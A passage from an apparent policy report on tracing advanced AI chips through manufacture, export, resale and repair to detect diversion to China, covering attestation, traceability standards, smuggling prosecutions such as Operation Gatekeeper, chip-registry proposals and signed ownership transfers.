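Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that buyers have always wanted to know whether a chip is authentic and how it reached them, but someone who diverts a chip to a private data centre is happy to have a genuine one and doesn't care about its history. Infineon, a German chip maker, relied on a factory-installed key instead of a paper trail for cost reasons. Its 2020 study found that secure rooms for final programming and testing would add $3 to the cost of a $2 microcontroller. Customers can use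 the key to confirm that a chip came from Infineon even if they have never seen its paperwork. An extra $3 would be trivial on an AI chip worth tens of thousands of dollars, so Infineon's reason for doing without the paper trail does not apply.

Two of Nvidia's fields could still help detect diversion. The first is the certificate's status. Nvidia can revoke a certificate or put it on hold without touching the chip, and anyone who later checked the chip would see the change. If a distributor reported a stolen consignment, Nvidia could flag every chip in it, although a thief who never ran attestation would not notice. The second, an optional field in the newest version, identifies a chip's connections to the switches that link it to other chips in the same system. If these connections changed between two checks, that could suggest someone had moved the chip to another machine.

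Attestation becomes far more useful when somebody holds a list that ties each certificate to a buyer. A single reply from a chip in the wrong place would then be enough to identify the company that last accepted responsibility for it. Nvidia runs the certificate system for its own devices, so it already knows which keys are genuine. But it often sells to server builders and distributors, so it would need their records to learn who ultimately received each chip.

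### Standards for tracing a single device

Chip buyers asked for a common way to identify parts because they wanted to investigate faults. SEMI's *Single Device Traceability Task Force* recounts that companies buying chips for their boards and systems wanted a standard they could cite in a purchase order. The supplier would mark each part with a unique identifier, and the customer would reject any part whose identifier was unreadable or did not match the shipping information. SEMI (2019) published the result as T23, which covers a device from manufacture to its place in the final system. Its stated purposes are performance and failure analysis.

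The T23 identifier deliberately does not reveal what a part is, how many the supplier has shipped or which lot it came from, because SEMI's task force worried that competitors or hackers could use that information. A customer who wants to know more asks the supplier, under a business relationship and a confidentiality agreement. If a package containing several dies fails in use, for example, the company that designed it sends the identifier to the packaging plant, which returns a manufacturing report and the identifiers of the parts inside. The company then asks the foundries about the dies directly, since it may not want the packaging plant to know what the dies do.

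This helps a company trace a fault but is poorly suited to a government tracing a chip. An export agent has no confidentiality agreement with the packaging plant, so the agent can't use the identifier to trace a chip without the power to compel an answer. The customer's check also covers only the parts that arrive, and a diverted chip would pass it. T23 is a quality-control standard, and the task force left counterfeiting to later work. SEMI also publishes T20, T21 and T22, whose titles refer to authenticating chips and certifying the organisations that handle them. Those standards address the sale of fakes as genuine, not the diversion of genuine chips.

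NIST's traceability framework targets fraud more directly. *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), a draft for public comment, proposed that companies store a record of each event in a product's life in a repository that their industry trusts. The draft had five types of record: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ (when a buyer puts the product to use). Each record contains a link to the one before it, and anyone with access can test that link cryptographically. The test would fail if a company had altered the earlier record.

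For an AI chip, the foundry would write a make record and a ship record, the packaging plant a receive record and an assemble record, and so on up to the data centre's employ record. The draft defined no types beyond these, but Pease and colleagues listed others as candidates for future research, including "split", for events such as cutting a wafer into chips, and "transfer", for changes of ownership or control through resale, leasing or movement across a border. Those two would matter most in a diversion case, because without them the chain has no standard way to link a wafer to its many dies or to continue after the first user.

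The cryptography also protects a record only after it is written, so it can't stop a company from entering a false one. A shell company could truthfully record that it had received 500 servers, falsely record that it had put them to use, and link the two entries correctly. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the integrity of the companies that contribute records. NIST published the final framework in September 2026 as *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues. It kept two features that make the framework easier for companies to adopt: there is no central repository, and selective disclosure lets a company share what a customer needs and withhold the rest. However, BIS would have to obtain access to each repository separately. NIST announced in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* that trial software was in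 final review.

Platform certificates come closest to addressing the problem of swapped chips. A platform certificate is a signed list of a particular computer's parts, bound to a security chip or similar identity in that computer. It can include each part's manufacturer, model and serial number. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium for hardware security, released the latest version of the platform certificate specification in January 2026. If a server left the factory with eight listed AI chips and an inspector later found a chip with an unlisted serial number in one of the slots, the inspector would know that a chip had been swapped.

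Computers legitimately change after they leave the factory, so the specification allows a delta certificate to record later changes. Resellers and system integrators can issue these, and any entity can issue a platform certificate, so the checker decides whose signature to trust. An operator that had sold eight chips and installed replacements could sign a delta certificate for the new ones, and a checker that accepted it would find nothing wrong. An export regulator would need a stricter policy, such as accepting changes only from the manufacturer or an authorised repairer, and asking what happened to the removed parts.

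NIST tested this approach on laptops and servers with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and others (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*). The manufacturer stored a signed description in each machine, the buyer compared it with the actual parts on delivery, and monitoring software then checked for unauthorised swaps. The paper lists theft among the risks to supply chains, along with counterfeiting and tampering, but its checks protect a buyer who wants an unaltered machine and cover a single sale from manufacturer to customer. The same tools would serve an export regulator only if the regulator, or someone it trusted, ran them.

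Chip companies have shown limited enthusiasm for compulsory measures. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, asked NIST not to advance even well-meaning efforts that could raise its members' compliance costs. At a NIST workshop in January 2026, Lightman and colleagues report, companies agreed that traceability was too large a problem for any of them to solve alone, but few wanted to replace their own systems and they did not agree on who should pay. A group of cloud and chip companies aimed to agree on a minimum set of data within about six months and then run a trial. Another group, which included government agencies, wanted regulation requiring companies in the chip supply chain to identify themselves with standard organisation codes. NIST planned to start on a prototype in 2026 and hold a workshop on it in spring 2027.

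### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

Most of these identifiers do not exist until the foundry has finished its work. One of the largest alleged diversions took place at the foundry stage, when the chips were still only dies.

An American trade list bars the Chinese technology company Huawei from receiving goods made with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020. Huawei nevertheless sold a processor for AI training, the Ascend 910B. Asia Times reported that in October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, published an analysis of the die from what it believed was a 910B, in a Huawei training card it had acquired. TSMC had made the die. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly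 matched the die.

Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect and had never launched the 910B, according to a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2024). Sophgo, an affiliate of the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei's product.

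Estimates of the scale came later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS report in which government officials put the number at more than 2 million dies, all of which Huawei had by then. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* cites Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, who estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching the design that Sophgo ordered. The two figures may be compatible, because Heim's is for chips produced and the officials' is for dies they believe Huawei received. Neither is a count of finished processors. Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs.

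Better identifiers on the dies would not have prevented this. The alleged deception concerned who was behind the order, so TSMC's records could have been accurate, with each wafer correctly assigned to Sophgo. If the dies stored their wafer codes, TSMC could have traced the die in the Huawei card back to the order, but only after somebody had bought the card and opened it. A device key would have helped even less, because a chip's designer decides which keys it contains and issues the certificates, and here the designer was the party under suspicion.

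The American response therefore focused on the customer. According to PhoneArena, the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to China on 11 November 2024. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies and issued a due-diligence rule for foundries and packaging plants. The rule presumes that advanced logic chips are subject to export controls.

BIS allowed three ways to overcome the presumption. First, the designer could have BIS approval or qualify as authorised, a status open in 2025 to companies based in Taiwan or listed partner countries and without a Chinese parent. Second, the foundry could package the chip itself outside China and confirm that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. Third, an approved packaging company could do the packaging and give the same confirmation. Because the limit applies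 to the whole package, a buyer can't stay under it by ordering several smaller dies and combining them, and someone has to know which dies went into which package.

The rule also requires foundries to send BIS quarterly reports on their sales to authorised designers, with a form for each designer that records the foundry's checks on it. Under this rule, a Chinese designer such as Sophgo could not have obtained a large AI die on its own assurances alone. A front company in a partner country would have been harder to catch, since its paperwork might have met the test and the foundry would have had to notice that its orders were too large for its business. The November 2026 amendments narrow that gap by leaving fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

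In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle an American investigation of its work for Sophgo. It was unclear how or when the matter would end (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). Six months later TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's 910C and again concluded that TSMC had made the dies (Bloomberg, 2025, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*). Huawei could have been using dies it already had, so the finding does not by itself show new shipments. Epoch AI expects Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, to depend much less on TSMC. Huawei has redesigned it around two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, probably because smaller dies are easier to make without defects.

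## Recording the export and the shipment

In most chip-smuggling cases that American prosecutors have brought, someone bought finished boards or servers in an ordinary-looking sale and then sent them on to China. Such a sale leaves commercial and customs papers. The United States has no registry of AI chips, so these papers are the main record of where most chips have gone.

### From the licence to the warehouse receipt

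The table follows the usual order, though a sale within the United States skips the licence and the export filing.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can see it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, or a note of the exception used | BIS issues the licence; the exporter decides that an exception applies | Exporter, BIS and the agencies it consults | Model, quantity, named parties |
| End-user statement | Buyer or final user | Seller, and BIS if it asks | Model, quantity, declared use |
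| Purchase order and invoice | Buyer writes the order, seller the invoice | Both companies, often their banks and customs | Model and quantity; some sellers add serial numbers |
| Electronic export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs | Description, classification number, quantity, value |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier or forwarder, from the shipper's description | Shipper, carrier, recipient, customs | Packages, weight, description |
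| Warehouse receipt | Warehouse | Its customer, and others by arrangement | Pallets or boxes; sometimes serial numbers |

Export and shipping documents describe chips mainly by model and quantity. If two boxes of H100s were swapped in transit, every document could still be accurate.

Export licences can impose conditions that apply long after delivery. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms BIS set in January 2026 for selling H200s to China. Licensees must document the chips' downstream users, restrict resale and re-export, and prevent unauthorised remote use by third parties. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit those terms well once the chips are in China. The same policy routes the chips from Taiwan through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. Each chip's identity could also be recorded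 there before it leaves the country.

The end-user statement is the buyer's written promise about who will use the chips and for what. It is the export record most relevant to diversion, and also the hardest for the seller to check, because the buyer writes it. If the buyer is a reseller, the promise may be about a company the seller has never dealt with.

Exporters submit the export filing to the government through the Automated Export System. They must file for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent. When the system accepts a filing, it returns an Internal Transaction Number, which proves that somebody filed but not that the contents are true. Knowingly filing false information is a federal crime, however. Avellar and Grunewald note that the government keeps these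 filings from the public, so an outside auditor would need BIS to arrange access.

The filing duty covers goods leaving the United States. A server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia leaves no entry in the American system, so an investigator has to look for it in foreign customs data. Using such data, C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so a shipment under a false description would not appear, and C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

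An air waybill accompanies air freight, and a bill of lading accompanies freight by sea or other transport. Both list the contents and the parties, but the carrier relies on the shipper for the description and rarely has a reason to open the boxes. The warehouse receipt is often the last document and the only one that someone at the destination writes. It confirms only that a certain number of packages arrived.

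Part 762 of the EAR requires the parties to an export to keep such records and produce them when BIS asks. Before the November 2026 rule amended Part 762, they had to keep the records for five years from the export or from any later re-export or diversion they knew about. Avellar and Grunewald see a larger gap than the time limit in the duty's failure to cover inventory logs, which means a company must be able to show what it bought and sold but not what it still has. BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with "validated end user" status, a form of advance approval.

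### Operation Gatekeeper

An American investigation called Operation Gatekeeper is the most detailed public example of what false papers can hide. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using falsified shipping papers to conceal what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

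The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the purchases from court papers. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 boards, each with eight H100 chips, from Lenovo, the computer maker, for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 a chip. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

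Lenovo did not need a licence or an export filing, because selling boards to a company in Houston is not an export. It told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

Hsu next ordered 300 boards carrying 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the user. A Hong Kong logistics company had sent him the deposit. BIS detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, investigators found "incorrect and misclassified shipping information" on the goods they seized there.

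Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, are charged over what followed. Both have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. Prosecutors allege that Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, directed workers at several warehouses to cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and that the group then exported the chips as generic computer parts. They accuse Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of helping the owners try to recover chips that the government had detained.

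Fox's affidavit supporting the charge against Yuan describes how little each company along the way had in writing. The firm that ran the New Jersey warehouse received orders giving the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but not their contents. A New York shipping company had filed a series of exports to Canada between March and May 2025, describing the goods as adapters that needed no licence and leaving the classification number blank. The American company named in the filings had an address in a co-working space, where nobody had heard of it, and agents could find no valid bank account for it.

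BIS could have seen those filings at any time, but the agents searched for them only in May 2025, after a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse. A search for adapters without a classification number would presumably also return many real adapters, so the warning signs were probably less obvious at the time than they look in hindsight.

When agents removed the chips, the owners believed that an undercover agent had stolen them. One alleged conspirator offered $1 million for their return if a team could inspect the goods first. The inspectors brought an inventory that began with 91 H200 boards, the same number BIS later detained. The smugglers' private list was a better custody record than anything in the customs system. BIS valued the detained goods at about $30.3 million.

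Fox alleges that members of the group then discussed which contracts, purchase orders and invoices they would have to produce to account for the goods. Yuan allegedly warned that the dates would be wrong and that officials would have doubts. This gives checkers a reason to compare a company's own papers with records it does not control, such as a bank's or a carrier's.

The agents followed another batch more closely because an employee of Yuan's company was cooperating with them and told them about the Nvidia chips stored in its office. On 3 June the packing slip listed a company in Germany as the destination. By 6 June new papers listed a company in Taiwan instead and described the goods as modules that connect parts of a computer. An inspector who saw only one set of papers could not have noticed the change. When the agents opened the 26 boxes, they found 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

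The Department of Justice said it had seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The $160 million figure covers attempted as well as completed exports, so it doesn't measure what reached China. Fox reports that the Houston company's purchases from its technology supplier totalled at least $60 million.

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. He faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge and five on the export charge, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Yuan faces up to 20 years if convicted, and Gong up to ten. Actual sentences can be much shorter. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a defendant in a separate AI chip case to one year and one day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

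By then BIS could license the H200 for sale to China, but that did not excuse earlier unlicensed exports. Larger cases have followed. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company over servers sent to China. Prosecutors allege that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

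### Tracing a sample through the papers

Avellar and Grunewald's documentation check follows a random sample of chips through their paperwork. BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's own compliance staff could carry it out. The reviewer first compares the licence or exception with the order, invoice, end-user statement and export filing, looking for differences in the parties, quantities or destinations. The reviewer then checks whether the goods moved as declared by comparing the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving reports and inventory logs.

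BIS already has the legal power to do all of this, though Avellar and Grunewald could not tell how systematically it does so. They suggest that companies upload their documents to a BIS platform, where language models would do much of the reading. That could make it affordable to compare the documents for every declared shipment rather than a sample.

The weak point of the method is its reliance on papers, not the sampling. Suppose smugglers have diverted 400 of the 10,000 chips an exporter shipped, and a reviewer traces 100 of the 10,000 at random. The sample has about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.96^100) of including at least one diverted chip, but the reviewer will notice the diversion only if something in that chip's papers is wrong or missing. If the smugglers have prepared convincing papers for 90 percent of the diverted chips, only 40 chips can expose the scheme, and the chance of detection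 falls to about 33 percent (1 − 0.996^100). If they have convincing papers for all 400, the chance is zero for a sample of any size.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the check's effectiveness as low, by which they mean that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it. They expect it to work by itself only against people of low to moderate sophistication, since documents can be forged and companies can hide what they are doing behind complicated corporate structures. The rating is their judgement rather than the result of a test, but Gatekeeper supports it. Hsu ran a small company, and his false statements got the first consignment to Hong Kong.

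Because it is hard to establish liability after a resale, Avellar and Grunewald would use the check mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. The check would also leave out indirect sales, which is how the chips in Gatekeeper moved. In that case, Lenovo's invoice listed H100s but showed no export, and the filings for Canada recorded an export but no H100s. To connect them, a reviewer would have needed a chip's identity in both sets of papers.

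A documentation check would still be worth running, because it is cheap and needs no access to a data centre. It would catch careless mistakes and force a dishonest company to make more false statements that an investigator could later check against the goods.

### Who is liable after a resale

Once a distributor or reseller has resold a chip, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for what happens to it unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert it. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

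BIS's guidance requires exporters to inquire further when they see a red flag, which is a sign that the goods may be going to an unauthorised user or use. Avellar and Grunewald give two examples: an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, and a configuration that wouldn't suit the place where the buyer says it will install the equipment. Sellers also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about how they will use the chips.

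A seller who asks and receives a convincing lie is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one who never asked. The rule gives companies good reason to collect end-user statements, but less reason to check those that look right. Grunewald told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and not be to blame if a server builder neglected its own, and that the question for a company like Lenovo is whether it should have done better. A shell company ordering tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips might seem suspicious, but how the orders looked at the time depends on what Hsu told the sellers. Lenovo says it has a rigorous compliance programme and cooperated fully with the authorities.

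Foreign resellers are liable too, because the EAR continue to apply to the goods after they leave the United States. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own. In a criminal case, the Department of Justice must obtain an indictment and usually an extradition. Well before then, an investigator may need the reseller's purchase and stock records, and Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through a foreign company without formal cooperation from its government.

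The November 2026 rule on remote use applies the same standard to exporters, who need a licence if they have knowledge, at the time of the sale, that the chips will go into a data centre the rule covers. Morrison Foerster notes that if the use changes after the sale, the rule applies even if the company then holding the chips took no part in the original sale. That company can't use the first seller's paperwork as a defence.

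### Finding out who is behind a buyer

Exporters usually check customers mainly by collecting basic information, such as a registered name, an address, an incorporation date and financial statements, all of which a front company can supply. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the exporter also identify the company's directors, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and the buildings where it will put the chips, then check the names against the American lists of restricted parties. Commercial databases can do much of the searching, but they are only as reliable as the corporate records they draw on.

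Avellar and Grunewald rate this check medium, above tracing documents, because it examines the buyer as well as the buyer's papers. It happens before the sale, so it can't detect what an acceptable buyer does afterwards. BIS's November rule made some of this work compulsory. Chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must look into whether persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China, have any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers.

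Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, is the best-known test of such checks. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and the *New York Times*, describes it as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with US$4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's corporate records and found an unclear network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This finding does not establish who controls the company or that any chip left an authorised site.

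Megaspeed's ownership would matter even if every chip had stayed in place. American rules require a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. Sales to Megaspeed without a licence could have been violations on the day of delivery if it had such a parent and lawful if it didn't, and the shipping papers would look the same either way.

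In December 2026 the Department of Justice went further than C4ADS and unsealed an indictment accusing the head of a Chinese electronics company of plotting with others, on Megaspeed's behalf, to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The indictment also connects Megaspeed to the $2.5 billion Super Micro case (Viviani, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, 2026). One defendant in that case pleaded guilty in October, and Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

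The claims about Megaspeed remain allegations. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips has separate entries for Megaspeed and Super Micro. If prosecutors prove that the two cases involve some of the same servers, Epoch AI may have counted those servers twice.

### Trackers in the shipments

US authorities have also tracked some shipments without relying on documents. In August 2025 Reuters reported that they had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips (republished by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters it was limited to shipments under investigation. Five other people in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro.

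The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two people said that in one 2024 case, some were inside the servers themselves. BIS is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may take part. American agencies have used trackers for decades to follow export-controlled goods such as aircraft parts. Dell said it was not aware of a government programme to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products, which does not rule out somebody else adding them later.

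A tracker records where a box is at a given time, whatever its handlers have written down. If the receiving report lists a consignment in Kuala Lumpur but the tracker is in Shenzhen, either the report is false or somebody has moved the goods since. The signal can also arrive while the goods are still moving, when agents may be able to stop them. In Gatekeeper, agents had to rely on an insider and a visit to the warehouse instead to follow the 85 A100s.

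A tracker does not show who holds the box or which chips are in it, so investigators still need the papers. It also cannot show whether someone has taken the chips out. One person told Reuters they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers, so if a signal stops, someone may have found the tracker or its battery may have run out. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities use trackers or when they began using them against chip smugglers.

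## Keeping the record going through resale and repair

A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the server. The chips may be used for years and change hands several times, but most records about them end with the first sale. In 2023, CNAS called this a primary enforcement problem because BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be.

### Where the trail breaks

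The chain of custody usually breaks first at small resellers. A firm that handles a few servers at a time has little reason to record which serial number went to which customer. If the firm is abroad, BIS may need a foreign government's help to see the records it does keep.

Leasing moves a chip without changing its owner, so a registry that listed only owners would show no change if a lessee took the servers to another country.

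Repair breaks the links between identifiers. When a technician moves a working board from one broken server into another, the builder's list of which boards are in which servers becomes wrong. Spare chips are even harder to track because they sit switched off in a storeroom, where they can't respond to attestation requests and a missing one leaves no empty slot in a rack.

How often operators replace chips affects how easily an auditor can notice a diversion. CNAS estimated that 5 percent of A100s fail each year by taking the rate of about 0.9 percent implied by Nvidia's specification and assuming that chips in heavy use fail about five times as often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which found that operators physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That is only about five chips a year at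 one site, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. But at 0.45 percent, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year instead of 500, and an auditor who learned that 400 had left in a year would have good reason to ask why.

When an owner goes bankrupt, an administrator sells the servers to pay creditors, perhaps in mixed lots and after the staff who kept the inventory have left. The company responsible for the chips may then cease to exist. A chip's record is meant to end when the chip is scrapped. Once an owner reports a chip destroyed, nobody expects to find it, so a registry needs evidence that it was, such as a recycler's list of the serial numbers it received.

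### Proposals for a chip registry

Under published proposals for a chip registry, each chip has an identity, and companies report to a central list when it changes hands. The proposals differ in who has to report, how much the list contains and who it is for.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes tracking chips from the foundry onward in a directory of chip owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the range that efficient AI training requires, so Shavit thinks inspectors could count the chips reliably there. An international consortium of governments would do the monitoring. Someone would have to update the directory whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip. If one owner reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the consortium could investigate. Rival governments would all have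 to trust the directory, because it is meant to help them check each other's AI training.

CNAS proposed a narrower registry in the same year, for exported chips only and under BIS's control. Exporters would supply the first entries as a condition of a licence that BIS would normally grant. BIS already had a similar reporting rule for certain high-performance computers. After the first entries, owners would report whenever they resold, destroyed or lost a chip.

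*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) describes a ledger to which producers, sellers and resellers would all report transfers. Auditors would use it to detect diversion and decide who is liable. The paper considers it unlikely that a foundry would make "ghost chips" that it never registers, and suggests that instruments on the manufacturing equipment or monitoring purchases of materials could reveal them.

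*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal, would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add the chain of custody and random audits, and later add security features inside the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also from 2025, would store more information than the other proposals, including each chip's declared use, and could exchange data with customs authorities, cloud companies and chip sellers.

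*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) follows chips from fabrication to destruction and compares the registry to the accounts states keep of nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) return to a list of serial numbers and owners that BIS would keep, and would like it to cover re-exports from third countries as well as exports from the United States.

| Proposal | Who reports, and when | What the list holds | Who keeps or uses it | How errors come to light |
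|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Companies in the supply chain, then owners on resale or damage | Chip identity and owner | A consortium of governments, for all parties | Random checks on chips; inspections of data centres |
| CNAS | Exporters at first, then owners on resale, destruction or loss | Chip identity and owner | BIS | Random checks on chips, with a new selection every two weeks |
| Sastry and colleagues | Producers, sellers and resellers, at each transfer | Transfers of each chip | Policymakers and auditors | Audits of the ledger |
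| *Toward a Global Regime* | Starts with registration at manufacture | Serial number, ownership history, declared use, transfers between organisations or across borders | Auditors, with links to customs and industry | Audits that compare the list with a facility's logs |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Exporters and, ideally, re-exporters | Serial number and owner | BIS | Cross-checks between reports; short-notice requests to send in a chip |

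Cross-checking reports is a cheaper way to find errors than checking the chips themselves. If a reseller in Malaysia reports selling a chip that the registry lists under a company in Texas, at least one entry is missing, and BIS can ask both companies about it. Cross-checks can't find an error when nobody makes a second report, so most of the proposals also include some way of checking the chips.

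A registry that starts late will also be missing chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might never locate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* urged governments to begin tracking existing chips, and gave the resale of H100s during 2025 as an example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would trace existing chips through the previous few years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders. Those records could list a smuggled chip under its last invoiced buyer. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved by the end of 2025 would therefore be registered to front companies, many of which may have closed.

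### Transfers that both parties sign

A transfer record links a change of holder to one identified chip and to the named parties. If the seller alone can write it, a dishonest seller can assign a chip to a company that never agreed to take it. The seller has a motive to do so if the rules make the latest recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Requiring a digital signature from each party would prevent this.

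The closest published model, from another field, is FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026). This industry specification lets a new device, such as an industrial sensor or a server, find its rightful owner's network and connect securely. The device may pass through several sellers before anyone switches it on, so each owner signs it over to the next in a digital document called an ownership voucher.

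1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the public key in the device. The voucher starts with that public key.
2. To sell the device, the manufacturer uses its private key to sign the buyer's public key, and adds the result to the voucher. Each later seller does the same for the next buyer, and the device can stay in its box throughout.
3. The final owner switches the device on and sends it the voucher. The owner also signs a fresh random number from the device, to show that it has the private key that matches the last entry.
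4. The device compares the manufacturer's public key with its stored fingerprint, and then checks the signatures in order until it reaches the final owner.

If a device passes from manufacturer A through resellers B and C to final owner D, the voucher contains *p*<sub>A</sub>, Sign(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>), Sign(*s*<sub>B</sub>, *p*<sub>C</sub>) and Sign(*s*<sub>C</sub>, *p*<sub>D</sub>), where *s* is a private key and *p* a public one. The entries also identify the device and its model. If anyone replaces a key in the middle, the signature on it fails verification.

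A chip registry could use this structure for sales between resellers, since no one would need to unpack or power on a chip to transfer it. Among other changes, the registry would have to require the buyer's signature at each step, because the voucher needs only the seller's. If *T* is a statement containing the chip's identity, the date and both public keys, the record would be complete only when it held the seller's signature, Sign(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *T*), and the buyer's, Sign(*s*<sub>B</sub>, *T*).

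The keys in a voucher also don't include company names. The FIDO Alliance lets companies change their keys from time to time, which makes it harder for an attacker to map the flow of devices from factory to user. An export regulator wants that map, so it would need a private list matching each key to a verified company. The FIDO Alliance acknowledges that someone could keep such a list, but the specification doesn't cover it.

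Once the final owner has connected a device, it receives new credentials, and the owner can create a new, empty voucher for reselling it. Under the FIDO Alliance's specification, the owner's key is also replaced at this point so that outsiders can't link the old voucher to the new one, although the device's certificate may still reveal the connection. A chip registry would have to keep the old voucher and attach the new one to it.

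OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, part of an open-source design for security chips, enforces a similar rule in hardware. The chip accepts a new owner only after it receives properly signed commands. Either the current owner or the company that created the chip can endorse the new owner's keys, so a transfer could still be possible if a bankrupt owner's keys are lost. Each command contains a random number that changes after a successful request, so nobody can reuse an old command. After the transfer, the chip uses its new owner identity in attestation. Nvidia's attestation replies have no field for the owner, so a similar feature in an AI chip would let a checker compare the owner the chip reports with the owner in the registry.

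### What a signature does not prove

Two valid signatures on a transfer record prove that whoever controlled the two keys agreed to transfer that chip identity. Unless someone has copied a key, neither company can plausibly deny that agreement later.

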